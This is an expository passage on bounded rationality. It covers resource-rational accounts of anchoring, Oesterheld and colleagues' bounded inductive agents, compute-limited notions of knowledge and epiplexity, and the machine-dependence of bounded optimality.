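In a 2020 paper on resource-rational analysis, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths describe how to apply the same idea to people. The theorist specifies the problem that people are solving, a set of procedures their minds might run, and the resources, such as time, that each procedure uses. The theorist then works out which procedure gives the best results once its use of resources is counted against it, compares its behaviour with people's, and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

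One example is anchoring. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number. They then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen it stop at 65. Psychologists usually cite this as an error, because the wheel gave no information about the percentage.

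Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman argued in 2018 that people start from a number they already have in mind and adjust it in small steps. Each step brings the estimate closer, on average, to what they would say after unlimited thought, but later steps help less and take just as much effort. Suppose that unlimited thought would lead to 35, each step removes 30% of the remaining distance, and a step is worth taking only if it reduces the error by at least 3 points. Someone who starts at 10 should then stop after three steps, at about 26, and someone who starts at 65 should stop after four, at about 42. I chose these figures to give results near the real estimates, so the match is not evidence for the theory.

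The theory makes the testable prediction that anchoring should shrink when the penalty for thinking is smaller or the penalty for mistakes is larger. If a step counts as only 1 point of error, for example, the two people should stop at about 32 and 37. Lieder and his colleagues tested this by varying the penalties for time and for errors separately. People adjusted further when the penalty for errors was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher. However, Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. This may be because money helps only people who know in which direction to adjust, as Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson found in 2010. Anchoring may also have other causes, such as the first number bringing to mind facts that fit it.

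Critics object that counting the resources used in thinking makes the optimisation harder. Finding the best action is often intractable, and the mind would also have to find the best computation to go with it. Rich and colleagues describe the usual reply, which is that people use a heuristic to choose their heuristics. That seems right, but the theory then no longer implies that people choose their procedures optimally, and it has to explain where the heuristic for choosing came from.

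### Learning which promises to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a less demanding standard for an agent's early decisions. The agent faces an endless series of choices and has to learn to choose well eventually. For example, one option might give a reward of 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0, while another gives a certain reward of 0.6. An agent that can't predict such digits better than chance should take the 0.6.

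Before each choice, the agent estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are fast programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

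Suppose one hypothesis always recommends the certain payment of 0.6 and promises 0.6. That promise always holds, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually estimate at least 0.6. By the first condition, the agent must then earn at least 0.6 on average. Betting on the digits earns only about 0.5, so the agent has to take the certain payment nearly every time. If the certain payment were 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended betting on the digits and promised 0.49 would push the agent towards doing so.

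Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction before each choice. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the digits loses about 0.4 whenever it wins with a full bid, so it soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. The allowances shrink over time, and the agent's average overestimate shrinks with them.

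The agent needs slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. If it ran as fast as they do, one of them could predict its choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow this advice, so it would never get the test results it needs to reject the hypothesis. This is Putnam's argument with a hypothesis in place of the adversarial sequence.

The theory also covers choices whose rewards depend on the agent itself. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that always knew what it would choose and always took the better option would contradict itself. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option, because the second has given 0 every time the agent tried it.

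Unlike bounded-optimal programs, these agents come with a general method of construction, but they have to behave sensibly only in the limit, so the theory, like logical induction, permits any number of foolish early decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could determine how best to use ten hours of computation on any given problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

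### Knowledge within a work budget

Two proposals from 2026 make knowledge and information depend on how much computation is available. Sunehag counts a system as knowing how to do something if it can do it within a given amount of work and with a given amount of outside help. He defines the system's grasp of a task as the performance it can reach with each amount of work when the help is held fixed. A system with little grasp may still succeed by doing a lot of work, which he calls grind.

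For example, suppose a system can check whether a 20-bit string is the right one, and searches by trying strings in order. In one sense it already has the answer, because its checking program accepts only one string. But if that string comes last, finding it takes 2²⁰ tests, or about a million. Each bit of the answer given to the system halves that number. With a budget of 1,000 tests, the system needs to be given 11 bits, so at that budget it doesn't have the answer by itself.

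The same approach can distinguish two language models that can both produce a correct answer. If one succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the other in 40%, the first needs 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success, and the second needs five.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a time limit to information. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within the limit, and choose the one with the smallest value of

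|P| + the expected number of bits needed to encode X using P's probabilities.

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

Suppose a good pseudorandom generator turns a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computation could try every seed, so for that observer the output contains at most 256 bits of randomness. A polynomial-time observer can't distinguish the output from a million coin tosses, so for that observer it has about a million bits of randomness and almost no structure. This assumes that such generators exist, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

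Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict a row of 64 black and white cells after 48 updates. In each update, a simple rule sets every cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the final row perfectly, so there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so nearly everything looked random. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, which indicates high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, and an observer with enough time could predict the final row exactly under any of them.

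For a fixed time limit and data with computable probabilities, epiplexity is computable in principle, because one could try every program up to about the length of the data. The length of the shortest program with no time limit is not computable. But the search for epiplexity is intractable, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it from how a neural network's errors fall during training. Their simpler estimate is usually several times larger than their more rigorous one, although the two tend to rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither estimate provides a low-compute signal for guiding a network's training step by step.

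### The cost of finding the best program

Bounded optimality has the same difficulty as epiplexity. If a machine has finite memory and a finite lifetime, and a program can simulate its environments, one could find the best program by testing every possible program, but 2^(2²⁶) programs are too many to test. Bounded optimality may therefore be another ideal that people can't reach. The machine could still run the best program if somebody supplied it, whereas no machine could run AIXI.

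Russell and Subramanian reply that the agent doesn't have to do the search. A designer can do it once, and the sorter can then use the result on millions of letters. Sunehag's framework counts the designer's work separately, as the work needed to produce a capable system. If a table of chess endings takes a week to build and saves a second per move, it makes up for the building time after about 600,000 moves. But designers have limited time too, and if we count their work, we need a standard for how they should use that time.

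A learning process can also do the search. Russell and Subramanian proved that if the mail sorter learns its networks from examples, and each network is probably close to the best one of its speed, then the whole program is probably close to optimal. For instance, if each network's accuracy is within 0.02 of the best and the estimate of that accuracy is within 0.01, the program is within 0.04 of optimal. Some kinds of rule need only a manageable number of examples, but finding the rule that fits them best can still be intractable. In 2006, two groups proved that this is NP-hard even for rules that only compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Rich and colleagues argued that evolution faces a similar problem.

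### Dependence on the machine

The best program also depends on the machine. Suppose program A takes 1 second and is right 70% of the time, while program B takes 4 seconds and is right 95% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each second of delay subtracts 0.1, A is worth 0.60 on average and B 0.55. On a machine twice as fast, A is worth 0.65 and B 0.75. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that their standard is machine-dependent. They speculate that good designs will stay good over a fairly wide range of speeds, as long as the machine is neither very small nor powerful enough to compute the ideal choice.

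Bounded optimality's dependence on an agent's hardware is less troubling than AIXI's dependence on a universal machine. The hardware's speed and memory are physical facts, whereas nothing about an agent determines which universal machine should define its prior. However, a bounded-optimal agent can still perform badly. For example, a pocket calculator running the best chess program that fits in its memory would be bounded-optimal but would lose to most club players.

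It is hard to say where an agent's machine ends and its program begins. If we count everything about an agent as its machine, it has only one program to run, so it is automatically optimal. Sunehag raises a similar problem for language models, which often run inside a larger program that tests their answers and prompts them to try again. Whether the model knows something may depend on whether we count that program as part of it.

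For people, experiments can test where the boundary between machine and program lies. In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student who could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, largely by grouping them into running times and other familiar numbers, but his memory for letters hadn't improved. A psychologist who treated seven digits as a fixed limit of the student's machine would have called his original performance optimal, even though the same machine could do better with a different program.
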